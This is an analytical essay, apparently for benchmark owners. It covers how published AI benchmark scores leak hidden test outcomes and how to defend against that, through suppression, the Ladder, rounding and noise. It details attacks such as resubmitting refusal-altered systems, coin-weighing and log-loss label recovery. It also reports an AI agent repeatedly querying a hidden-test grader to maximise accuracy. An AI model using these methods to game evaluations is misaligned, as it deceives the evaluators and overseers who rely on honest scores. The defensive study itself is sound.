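Suppression can work well against a passive reader who has a single report. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* rates suppression's protection of a single table as "good" and its protection against differencing between tables as "poor". *Frequency tables* requires the same cells to be blank in all linked tables. A benchmark owner can meet this condition more easily than a national statistical office, because the owner can put every slice into one set of equations and check all the hidden cells before publication.

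The owner should check more than simple subtraction. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* warns that cell suppression is designed to stop only attackers who add, subtract and multiply by fixed numbers. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) go beyond this arithmetic. Their method generates statements about the records behind a set of published totals, then uses integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions, to test whether each statement holds in every dataset that fits the totals. On US household census data, it found statements that were certain to be true even though the totals were too sparse to reconstruct the whole dataset.

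An owner can use the same kind of test on a benchmark report. For each hidden item, they use the program to look for two sets of outcomes that match every published score, one in which the system passed the item and one in which it failed. If both exist for every hidden item, as they do for the chemistry item in the protected table, no calculation from the report alone can determine any of those outcomes. Leaving the cell blank doesn't stop a reader from guessing, though. If a system passes 95% of the other chemistry items, it probably passed the hidden one too.

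## What if the reader can also submit systems for scoring?

The protected 40-item table hides whether the system passed the only chemistry item with a figure. The system's developer can find out by submitting a copy that refuses every chemistry question with a figure but otherwise gives the same replies. The original passed 27 of the 40 items. If the copy passes 26, the original passed the hidden item, and if the copy also passes 27, the original failed it.

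A minimum cell size can't prevent this, because both scores cover all 40 items and only the difference between the two submissions isolates a single item. Complementary suppression doesn't help either, because the two overall scores would still reveal the outcome even if the owner hid every cell, row total and column total.

Statistical agencies designed their rules for data that an intruder can't change. For example, a mining company can't set a rival's turnover to zero and ask the agency for a new regional total. But a developer can submit a version of their system that deliberately fails any set of questions that a simple rule can pick out, such as those that mention mercury. The drop in the total then gives the original system's score on those questions. The developer doesn't need to have seen the questions, so this works even if the benchmark's owner runs the system on isolated computers.

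### How many submissions reveal a whole test?

A developer who has logged the prompts can single out any item. They store one reply to each prompt and submit all the replies, then make further submissions that each refuse a different item. If the number of passes drops by one, the system had passed the refused item. A test with 1,000 items takes 1,000 submissions, one with every reply and 999 with a refusal, because the last item's outcome follows from the total and the other 999 outcomes.

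The developer needs far fewer submissions if each one refuses many items. Suppose a test has four items, and the developer answers three of them each time:

| Submission | Items answered | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 2 |
| 2 | A, C, D | 3 |
| 3 | B, C, D | 2 |

The three counts sum to 7. That sum includes A, B and C twice each and D three times, so it can be odd only if the system passed D. Subtracting D's pass from each count leaves one pass among A and B, two among A and C, and one among B and C, so the system must have passed A and C and failed B. The same steps work for any combination of passes and failures, so three submissions always reveal all four results.

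Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem. Someone has *n* coins, some of them counterfeit and lighter than the rest, and a scale that shows exact weights. Each weighing shows how many counterfeits are in a group, just as each score shows how many of the answered items the system passed. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, gives the smallest number of weighings that is always enough, if the person plans them all in advance. For large *n*, it is approximately

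2*n* ÷ log₂ *n*.

For 1,000 items, this is 2,000 ÷ 9.97, or about 200 submissions. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the exact number for a test of this size may differ somewhat. Galvin credits the schemes that achieve this number to Cantor and Mills and, independently, to Lindström. According to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012), Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that about 3.2*n* ÷ log₂ *n* weighings are enough, or 318 for 1,000 items.

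Galvin also explains why the number of submissions can't be much lower. If each item is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, 1,000 outcomes contain 1,000 bits of information. A count of passes has 1,001 possible values, from 0 to 1,000, so it provides less than 10 bits, and the developer needs at least 101 submissions. But the counts are not equally likely. When a system answers all 1,000 items, the number of passes will almost always be between 450 and 550, so the score provides only about 6 bits and the minimum rises to 166.

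The developer needs fewer submissions if they already know most of the outcomes. Suppose a system fails only one of the 1,000 items. The developer has it refuse 500 of them. If it passes 499 of the other 500, the failed item is among those it answered, and if it passes all 500, the failed item is among those it refused. The developer can find the item in 10 submissions by halving the remaining group each time.

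### What the count of 200 assumes

The developer must know the exact number of passes in every submission. For 1,000 items, a percentage score with one decimal place is enough, as long as the owner keeps the same items and always grades the same reply the same way. The developer's system must also recognise each prompt and return a stored reply rather than generate a new one. This is deliberate cheating, and a system that refuses half the questions would look suspicious. Plausible replies that the developer knows to be wrong would be less obvious.

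The calculation is manageable. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites an efficient method by Bshouty for the case with two possible values.

An owner could withhold a submission's score if its replies differ from an earlier submission's on fewer than, say, five items. This would block the copy that refused one chemistry item, but not submissions that each refuse a random half of the items, because any two of those will differ on about half the test. Agencies have a similar problem when intruders combine earlier tables, but here the intruder also decides what goes into each table.

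The 200 submissions reveal whether each of the system's replies was right. On a true-or-false test, that is enough to work out every answer, but on a free-form test it reveals only the answers that the system already got right. The developer could make another 200 submissions with a different system's replies, but would learn new answers only where that system was right. On research problems that no available system can solve, the attack would show only that every reply was wrong.

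### Getting ahead with random guesses

Organisers of machine-learning contests studied this problem long before owners of AI benchmarks became concerned about it. In a typical contest on the website Kaggle, entrants receive the test data without the labels and upload their guesses. A public leaderboard shows their score on part of the test, and the organisers use the rest for the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a *boosting attack* that raises an entrant's public score without any attempt to solve the task. On a test with two possible labels, the entrant submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that get at least half the labels right. The entrant then submits the majority vote of these lists for each test item.

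With 4,000 labels, a random list usually scores within about a percentage point of 50%. The lists that the entrant keeps average about 50.6%, and this small advantage adds up when the entrant combines hundreds of lists by vote. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a probability of two thirds, the final list after *k* submissions on *n* labels beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). A rough calculation gives a score of about 57% after 400 submissions on 4,000 labels, or after 100 submissions on 1,000 labels.

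They simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attack pushed the public score well above 50%, but the same list scored about 50% on the other 8,000 labels, no better than random guessing.

Coin weighing would reveal all 4,000 labels after about 670 submissions, by which point the boosting attack would have reached only about 59%. But the boosting attack requires very little calculation and tolerates errors of up to 1.6 points in each reported score. The entrant also doesn't need to know which of the 12,000 labels count. Feldman and colleagues later improved the attack by giving higher-scoring lists more weight in the vote.

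### Scores that contain more than a count

Some contests ask for probabilities instead of labels and grade them by *log-loss*. The penalty for each item is the negative logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the correct label, and the score is the average penalty. An entrant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of correct labels produces a different score.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three possible labels. On the first item, the entrant gives the first two labels probabilities of *e*⁻² and *e*⁻¹, for penalties of 2 and 1. On the second item, the probabilities are *e*⁻⁸ and *e*⁻⁴, for penalties of 8 and 4. The third label gets the remaining probability each time. If the reported score, which is the average penalty, is 3, the two penalties must add up to 6. Only 2 +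 4 gives that total, so the first item has the first label and the second item has the second label.

Whitehill used the scores on his submissions to work out the test labels in a 2017 Kaggle contest on choosing treatments from cervical scans. The test had 512 images, each with one of three possible labels, and entrants could submit up to five times a day. He worked out the labels of four images per submission at first, then six. He recovered all 512 in fewer than 100 submissions, without training a system or downloading the images. His perfect score, tied with several others, put him fourth out of 848. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set, three quarters of which was new, and he fell to 225th.

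In that contest, the public score covered all 512 images. Whitehill also simulated a contest in which the public score covered an unknown quarter of the test. His method still got 93.6% of the labels right when the organisers reported scores to five decimal places, but only 38.8% when they reported one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single log-loss score can reveal every label if its precision is unlimited. For a test with two labels, 0 and 1, the entrant assigns a different prime number *p* to each item and submits *p*/(1 + *p*) as the probability of label 1. From the score, they can calculate the product of the primes whose items have label 1. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so this product identifies those items.

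In their example, five items have the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the score gives a product of 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth items have label 1, and the others have label 0.

The product soon becomes too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. In tests at standard precision, one score could reliably reveal up to 10 labels. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 25,000 labels in a set of film reviews by submitting once for every five labels. They also describe versions of the attack that work when the organiser adds noise to the scores.

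A third kind of score, the *AUC*, measures how well a system ranks items. Among all pairs of one positive and one negative item, it is the share in which the system gives the positive item the higher value. In *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015), an entrant gives four items the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and receives an AUC of 0.75. The only labelling that fits has the first and third items positive. A perfect AUC would have revealed less, because three labellings would fit it.

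On larger tests, an entrant can use the AUC to work out the labels at the two ends of the ranking first. If a test has 55 positive and 45 negative items and a system gets an AUC of 0.985, the 17 highest-ranked items must be positive and the 7 lowest-ranked must be negative. The entrant has to know how many items are positive and how many are negative. Trying every possible labelling works only on very small tests, because the number of labellings that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the number of items.

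### What a plain accuracy reveals

The single-score attack on log-loss has no equivalent for accuracy, except when a system passes every item or none. The difference between the two metrics is smaller over many submissions. By Galvin's argument, an entrant who planned every submission in advance would need at least 149 accuracy scores to recover the 512 labels in the cervical scan contest, while Whitehill needed almost 100 log-loss scores. For the 25,000 film reviews, the coin-weighing formula gives about 3,400 accuracy scores. Aggarwal and colleagues used 5,000 log-loss scores, though they didn't try to minimise the number. Reporting only accuracy therefore doesn't protect a benchmark from an entrant who can make hundreds of submissions.

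### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less about submissions that don't clearly improve on their earlier ones. Their method, the *Ladder*, keeps each team's best error rate so far and compares every new submission with it. If the best error rate is *b* and the new one is *e*, the Ladder releases *e* only if

*e* < *b* − margin.

Otherwise, it shows *b* again. An entrant who sees *b* again can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

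This greatly limits what an entrant can learn. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the error rate can improve only about 20 times before it reaches zero, however many submissions the entrant makes. In the boosting attack, each improvement also makes the next one less likely, because the next random list has to beat a higher score. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder by using only lists that had improved the score, but it still produced very little bias.

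Their guarantee concerns the gap between the best score on the leaderboard and the best performance that any of the submitted systems would achieve on new data of the same kind. After *k* submissions on *n* labels, this gap is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3).

The boosting attack can create a gap that grows in proportion to √*k* with ordinary scores, but the Ladder's limit grows only with the logarithm of *k*, even if the entrant bases every submission on all earlier scores. However, this guarantee is weak for a small test. For 100 submissions on 1,000 items, the limit is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points, before any constant factor.

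A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that calculates the margin from how much the two submissions' results differ across items. If a new submission fixes one mistake and changes nothing else, the improvement exactly equals the margin, and this version withholds the score. It would therefore stop the simplest attack, in which a developer changes one reply at a time.

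But the Ladder doesn't keep single outcomes secret from a developer who can solve some of the items. Suppose the developer's first submission deliberately gets one easy item wrong and refuses an item the developer is unsure about. The second submission corrects the easy item and tries a reply to the uncertain one. If the reply is right, the system passes two more items, which is enough for the Ladder to release the new score. If it is wrong, the system passes only one more, and the old score stays. The developer can therefore tell whether the reply was right. Each correct reply uses up one easy item, because the higher score becomes the new best, but a strong system has many to spare.

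Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, but the differences were not statistically significant. Although the Ladder did no harm in this test, the original contest had shown little overfitting, so the test doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

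The Ladder would have greater drawbacks on an AI leaderboard than in a contest. Contest entrants care about their best result, but customers also want to know how a developer's cheaper systems perform. If the owner ran one Ladder per developer, a small system that scored below the developer's flagship would get no score of its own. Developers would also not learn when an update made their system worse.

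### Does ordinary reuse do any harm?

Most entrants want to build a better system, not carry out these attacks. But each time they keep a change because it raised the test score, they may be adapting their system to chance features of the test. This is called *overfitting*, and it can happen even if nobody learns any of the answers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that a hidden test set doesn't prevent it.

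Researchers have found surprisingly little overfitting to public leaderboards. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public Kaggle rankings with the final rankings, which were based on separate test data used only once. If entrants had overfitted badly, those at the top of the public rankings should have dropped in the final ones. Across more than a hundred contests, the paper found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

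Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that developers had used for years, and tried to follow the original procedures. Systems scored 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet one. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new images explain most of these drops. Systems that scored better on the old test sets usually also scored better on the new ones.

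Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. Developers who use the test only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily, because they ignore the small differences an attacker would exploit.

Feldman and colleagues offer another explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels per image, so a random guess is almost always wrong and its score reveals very little. They prove that with *m* equally likely labels, an attacker needs at least about *m* times as many submissions as with two labels to gain the same advantage, as long as there are few submissions relative to the size of the test.

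An attacker rarely has to guess among all 1,000 labels, however. Feldman and colleagues attacked the 50,000 test images of ImageNet with the help of an existing system that was already right on 75.1% of them. They made 5,200 submissions with each of three strategies:

| Strategy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use the system's probabilities for all labels | 0.42 points |
| Attack only the 10,000 images on which the system was least confident | 1.44 points |
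| Also choose only between the system's top two labels | 3.0 points |

The best strategy turned the hardest images into two-option questions. Like ImageNet, free-form items resist attack because they have so many possible replies, and they lose this protection if the developer can narrow each item down to two candidates. But an honest developer is unlikely to do anything this elaborate by accident.

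More recent work mostly supports this picture. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, also notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than the worst-case theory suggests. It cites Arora and Zhang's proposal to measure overfitting by how much information is needed to describe a system to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. A system that stores a reply for every prompt needs a very long description, because a short one can't hold hundreds of test answers.

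*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites an exception, a 2026 experiment in which a single system, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. It also describes tuning on the test set as common practice. Most of the reassuring studies looked at a single score per submission, whereas many AI benchmarks give feedback on several criteria at once.

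These studies also measured only whether scores and rankings hold up on new data, but the owner of a held-out set fears that individual items will be compromised. A developer could learn 20 outcomes on a 1,000-item test without noticeably affecting the ranking, and those 20 items would still be compromised.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also benefit from repeated submissions without learning anything about individual items. If a developer submits several versions of a system and publishes only the highest score, part of that score will be luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March of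 that year. They saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

The researchers entered the same system twice under different names to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other systems in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger system, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine systems in between. A developer who could publish the better result and withdraw the other would gain several places in either case.

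The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that the best score rises with the number of versions, but they describe the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also correctly pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, but a developer who publishes the higher of two scores still benefits from this kind of random variation.

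Singh and colleagues recommended a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has adopted neither. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released system.

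Luck affects an Arena score less as new votes come in, but it stays in a held-out score because the test items don't change. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a system, each with a 70% chance of passing any item. If their results were independent, the best version would score about 73% on a test with 1,000 items and about 78% on one with 120. Versions of the same system tend to pass the same items, so the real gain would be smaller. To remove that gain, the test's owner would have to score the winning version again on items that weren't used to choose it.

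## Do more published slices make repeated submissions more dangerous?

The attacks in the last section used one overall score per submission. An owner who also publishes slices gives the developer several scores each time, so recovering outcomes takes far fewer submissions. Suppose a test has 1,000 items in ten subjects of 100 items each. A developer who can tell a prompt's subject can solve ten coin-weighing problems at once, one per subject. By the coin-weighing formula, the developer can then recover every outcome in about 30 submissions, compared with about 200 using only the overall score.

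Small cells make repeated submissions more dangerous. Three submissions are always enough to reveal the outcomes of the items in a four-item cell. If every cell in a published table had four items, the same three submissions would reveal every outcome in the table, however large it was. Hiding cells with fewer than five items hardly helps, because a five-item cell takes only one more submission.

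A developer may be less interested in the items than in making a system look better than it is. The Ladder limits this by releasing a score only when it clearly beats the best so far. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that this protection weakens when a leaderboard has many ways to be best.

### One leaderboard, many rankings

Allouah and Duchi study a *weighted leaderboard*, which measures every system on *d* criteria, such as its error rates on different slices. A user chooses a weight for each criterion. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If *r*₁ to *r*_d are a system's error rates and *w*₁ to *w*_d are the weights, the system's weighted score is

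*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*_d*r*_d,

and lower is better. In each round, a developer submits a system and a user asks for a weighting. The owner replies with one number, the best score that any system so far has achieved under that weighting.

*Who Defines "Best"?* describes a working prototype of such a leaderboard. Users weight slices of Chatbot Arena prompts and see how the ranking changes. About 30% of those prompts concern software and AI development, so the standard ranking reflects programmers' needs more than a hospital's.

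Many benchmark owners publish each system's score on every slice, so readers can calculate the ranking under any weighting. The dangers that Allouah and Duchi prove for weighted leaderboards therefore also apply to ordinary sliced reports.

### How often can a new system be best?

On a leaderboard with one score, a minimum margin limits how many records there can be, as in the Ladder. With several criteria, a system can set a record under one weighting without beating the earlier systems under another. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria, here called chemistry and physics:

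| System | Chemistry errors | Physics errors | Equal weights | Physics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The second system beats the first by 10 points under equal weights. The third doesn't set a record under equal weights, but it beats both earlier systems by at least 30 points if only physics counts. So all three have been best under some weighting, by at least 10 points.

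A system's *profile* is its list of error rates. The *frontier capacity* is the length of the longest possible sequence of profiles in which each beats all earlier ones by a given margin under some weighting that users may choose. It depends on the number of criteria, the margin and the permitted weightings.

If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows slowly. At a margin of 10 points, each criterion allows ten improvements, so ten criteria allow a sequence of at most 101 profiles. If users can combine criteria freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With two criteria, the profiles can lie along a curve that bends towards zero, so that each is lowest under a different combination of the criteria. With more criteria, the curve becomes a surface with room for far more such profiles. For a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi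 constructed 4,096 profiles that could each become best in turn.

### How large the test must be

The main result concerns the number of items, *n*, that an owner needs if the reported best scores are to stay close to what the systems would achieve on new items of the same kind. If the criteria are slices, *n* is the number of items in each slice. After *k* submissions, for a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, the required *n* grows in proportion to

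- log *k* if the number of criteria is fixed,
- √*k* if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log *k*.

Between these cases, the number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the square-root level. If submissions rise from a thousand to a million, log *k* only doubles, whereas √*k* grows about 32-fold. Since the logarithm grows so slowly, a fairly small number of criteria could be enough to reach the square-root level. But the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so an owner can't use it to calculate how many slices are safe on a test of 1,000 items.

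The proof shows how a developer can use a leaderboard that reports only the best score to answer almost any question about its test items. In the table above, the third system has a physics error rate of 10%, and the next best system has 40%. Suppose the developer wants to measure some property of the test items, and alters the third system so that this property moves its physics error rate by up to 2 points in either direction. The system will still be best at physics, so the owner has to report its score. If the owner reports 11%, the developer subtracts the 10% and learns that the property raised the rate by one point.

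The developer can repeat this with a new profile for each question, up to the frontier capacity. On a leaderboard with a single ranking, most of these submissions would fail to set a record, and the developer would learn little from them.

The last step of the proof uses a result from *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014). They considered someone who asks *k* questions about a population, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers, while the person answering has only a sample of *n* records. For the answers to stay accurate in the worst case, *n* must grow at least in proportion to √*k*. A weighted leaderboard with enough criteria can answer such questions, so it needs at least as many items.

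Allouah and Duchi prove that the required test size still grows like √*k* when the owner reveals only the name of the best system, not its score. The developer submits two systems with the same basic profile, one whose error rate depends on the unknown property and one whose error rate the developer knows. The winner's name shows which rate is lower. The developer can narrow down the unknown rate by repeating the comparison with other known rates.

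### Limiting what the owner releases

The ordinary Ladder doesn't work well when the weighting of subjects changes from user to user. Suppose the first system gets every chemistry item right and every physics item wrong, and the second does the reverse. If the current user cares only about chemistry, the second system is no improvement, so the ordinary Ladder would discard it. But the next user may care only about physics, for which the second system is perfect.

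Allouah and Duchi therefore propose the *Frontier Ladder*, which keeps a list of profiles and answers users from it. It adds a new profile only if that profile would improve on the list by a set margin under at least one permitted weighting. The frontier capacity limits how many profiles it can add, and random noise in both this check and the stored profiles further limits what developers can learn.

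The method extends the one-score *Shaky Ladder*, which Hardt introduced in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017). Hardt found that random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralised a majority-vote attack that works well against the ordinary Ladder. But on a test with 1,000 items, that standard deviation is about 9.5 percentage points, more than the gap between many neighbouring systems in a ranking.

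The owner can also restrict which comparisons users may make. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the required test size reaches the square-root level only when the number of criteria is of the same order as the number of submissions. If users can weight the criteria freely, it reaches that level when the number of criteria is of the order of the logarithm of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, that logarithm is about 9, so the two thresholds are far apart even though the constants are unknown.

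But this advantage applies only if the owner reports nothing except the best score so far on each slice. If the owner publishes every system's score on every slice, readers can combine the scores as they like. The restriction also prevents users from comparing systems across several slices. A hospital that needs both medical knowledge and good record keeping, for example, could no longer find the system with the best combination of the two.

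### An attack on four real benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested an attack on archived results from four language model benchmarks. Two come from Stanford's HELM project, and the others are LiveBench and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The archives give each system's score on every item, so the researchers could score new combinations of systems without running them.

The attacker submitted *routers*, programs that send each prompt to one of two existing systems. Each router chose between the two at random but always sent the same prompt to the same system. After thousands of submissions, the attacker selected routers that had scored well and built a final one from their majority vote. This is a version of the boosting attack in which the choice is between two systems instead of two labels.

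The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the owner releases an overall score only if it sets a new record. In the second, the owner releases a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Economists call the set of submissions that no other submission beats in this way a *Pareto frontier*.

In each of 250 trials, they split the items at random into a part that the attacker could use repeatedly and a held-out part for checking the results. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others:

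| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Score gap, task scores | Score gap, overall score | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

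The score gap is the largest difference during a trial, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on the held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile, so nine in ten trials had a gap no larger than the value shown. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial.

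On HELM Capabilities, the routers chose between xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, which ranked seventh and third on the full benchmark. The reused part had 1,064 items and the held-out part had 2,126. An average of about two random routers per trial produced any feedback when the owner released only overall scores that set a record, compared with about 1,018 when the owner released task scores.

With task scores released, the final router had an average rank of 1.34 on the reused items, compared with 3.18 when only overall scores were available. On the held-out items, the two versions had almost the same average rank against 68 real systems (5.67 and 5.68), so the gain on the reused items did not reflect a better router.

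The contrast is largest on HELM Lite. Random routers almost never set a record for the overall score, so the attacker received almost no scores. When the ten tasks were scored separately, nearly 13,000 of the 32,765 random routers got their scores released, because no earlier submission had beaten them on every task.

The attacker, though, chose routers by overall score rather than by individual task scores. They calculated the overall score of each released router and kept those above the midpoint between the two original systems' scores. The task scores mattered because they gave the owner a reason to release results that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If an owner already publishes the overall score of every submission, this attacker doesn't need the slices. The experiment is therefore a warning mainly for owners who rely on releasing only the best results.

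### Requiring a minimum improvement

Allouah and Duchi also tried requiring each new profile to beat all earlier submissions by a minimum margin under some weighting. A small margin worked much better when there was only one ranking. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point lowered the false-winner rate from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores.

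Larger margins further reduced the number of false winners but also hid real improvements, so the published best scores fell behind the systems' true performance. With task scores, this lag eventually made the score gap grow again on three of the four benchmarks.

### Overfitting to a test and recovering an item

The false winners had overfitted to the reused items as a set. This differs from recovering a particular item's outcome, which cell suppression is meant to prevent. The final router scores slightly higher than it should across hundreds of items, but its developer may not know any single outcome for certain. For example, if a boosting attack produces a list of labels that is 57% correct, each label has a 43% chance of being wrong.

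A benchmark with a million items could give reliable rankings for a very long time and still leak the outcomes of individual questions. If the owner publishes exact counts, a submitter can resubmit the same model, changed to refuse one question, and compare the counts to learn whether the original got that question right.

The number of releases matters for both problems. If the owner runs a separate Ladder for each of ten slices, a developer can pair an easy item with an uncertain reply in all ten at once and learn ten outcomes instead of one. The attack needs exact scores, because a single outcome on a slice of 100 items changes the score by only one point.

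The theory behind the square-root result is more closely related to keeping items secret. The attacker in Steinke and Ullman's proof first works out which records are in the sample, then uses this to ask a question on which the sample is misleading. In a related proof, the attacker starts with a list of 2*n* candidates, *n* of which are in the sample. After a number of questions proportional to *n*², the attacker can identify the sample with at most *n*/100 errors, or ten for a sample of 1,000.

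This would reveal which items are in the test, which matters for sets built from public documents, such as the Thai court decisions. But the attacker must already have the candidates, so the method can't reveal the text of an unknown question. Each record in the proof also contains its own secret encryption key, unlike real test items. For a test with 1,000 items, *n*² is a million, even before any constant factor, whereas coin weighing needs only about 200 exact scores. The proof still matters because it covers every practical method of giving accurate answers, including those that add noise.

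### How close is ordinary development to the worst case?

Allouah and Duchi stress that their theory describes the worst case and that their experiment is a deliberate attack. They did not measure how often ordinary development causes the same problem. That would require tracing which comparisons developers respond to, then checking the resulting improvements on new items. The danger may be smaller in practice, because changing the slice weights may change which system is best less often for real systems than for the constructed profiles. If a stronger system is usually stronger on every slice, few new submissions will set a record under an unusual weighting.

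The number of submissions in the experiment is high for one developer but not for a whole benchmark. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. These came from many entrants, most of whom presumably wanted to solve the tasks.

AI agents can make repeated testing much easier. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 that was supposed to develop a classification method. The agent wrote a program that sent different decision thresholds to the hidden-test grader and kept those with the highest accuracy. The log recorded 128 calls.

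Instructions also affect how much research agents overfit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports that agents overfitted little when told to try a range of approaches. When researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

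Restricting feedback can help when there is only one ranking. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let an AI model propose changes to a classification program over 200 rounds, all scored on the same evaluation set. With some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 0% by telling the model only whether a change had been accepted and demanding stronger evidence as the rounds went on. The final programs performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. Withholding only the scores would offer much less protection on a leaderboard with many rankings, because a developer can learn a great deal from the winners' names.

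## Do rounding, noise or limits on access work better than hiding cells?

Differencing depends on exact scores, and hiding some cells leaves the remaining scores exact. An owner can instead round every score, add random noise to it, or limit how often a developer can get scores.

### Rounding

Rounding percentages hides the least on small slices, where owners need it most. The table shows how many different numbers of passes can lie behind one rounded score:

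| Items in the slice | Whole percentages | Multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

If pass rates are rounded to the nearest 5%, a reader can still recover the exact number of passes on a slice of 20 items or fewer, because each possible number rounds to a different percentage. On a slice of 1,000 items, the same rounding leaves 50 possible numbers, but readers can no longer tell a system that passes 68% from one that passes 72%.

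The owner can also round the number of passes and calculate the percentage from the rounded number. Agencies usually round counts to multiples of 3 or 5. With multiples of 5, a one-item slice shows 0 passes whether or not the model passed the item. But rounding can make the scores of small slices inaccurate. In the 40-item table, 9 passes on 12 biology text items would become 10, or 83.3% instead of 75%. On 1,000 items, the same rounding changes the score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

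Readers can undo some of the rounding by combining figures. The system's biology results are 9 passes on text items, 3 on items with a figure and 12 in total, which round to 10, 5 and 10 when each is rounded to the nearest 5. The rounded text figure alone shows only that the count is between 8 and 12. But the system must have passed at least 8 text items and at least 3 with a figure, so the total is at least 11. A total that rounds to 10 is at most 12, so the text count must be 8 or 9. If there are four slices with three passes each, the reader can work out every count exactly. Each slice rounds to 5 and the total of 12 rounds to 10, and four numbers of at least 3 can only add up to 12 or less if each is exactly 3. *Frequency tables* therefore recommends against rounding every figure to the nearest multiple of a fixed number.

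The chapter prefers *controlled rounding*, in which a program moves each number to a neighbouring multiple so that the rounded table still adds up and readers have no mismatched sums to exploit. But the results can mislead in a small table. If the 40-item table is rounded this way to multiples of 5, with the smallest possible total change, it shows 5 passes on the 12 biology text items and 5 on the 6 with a figure. The system actually passed 75% of the text items and 50% of those with a figure, but it would appear to do twice as well on the figure items as on the text items.

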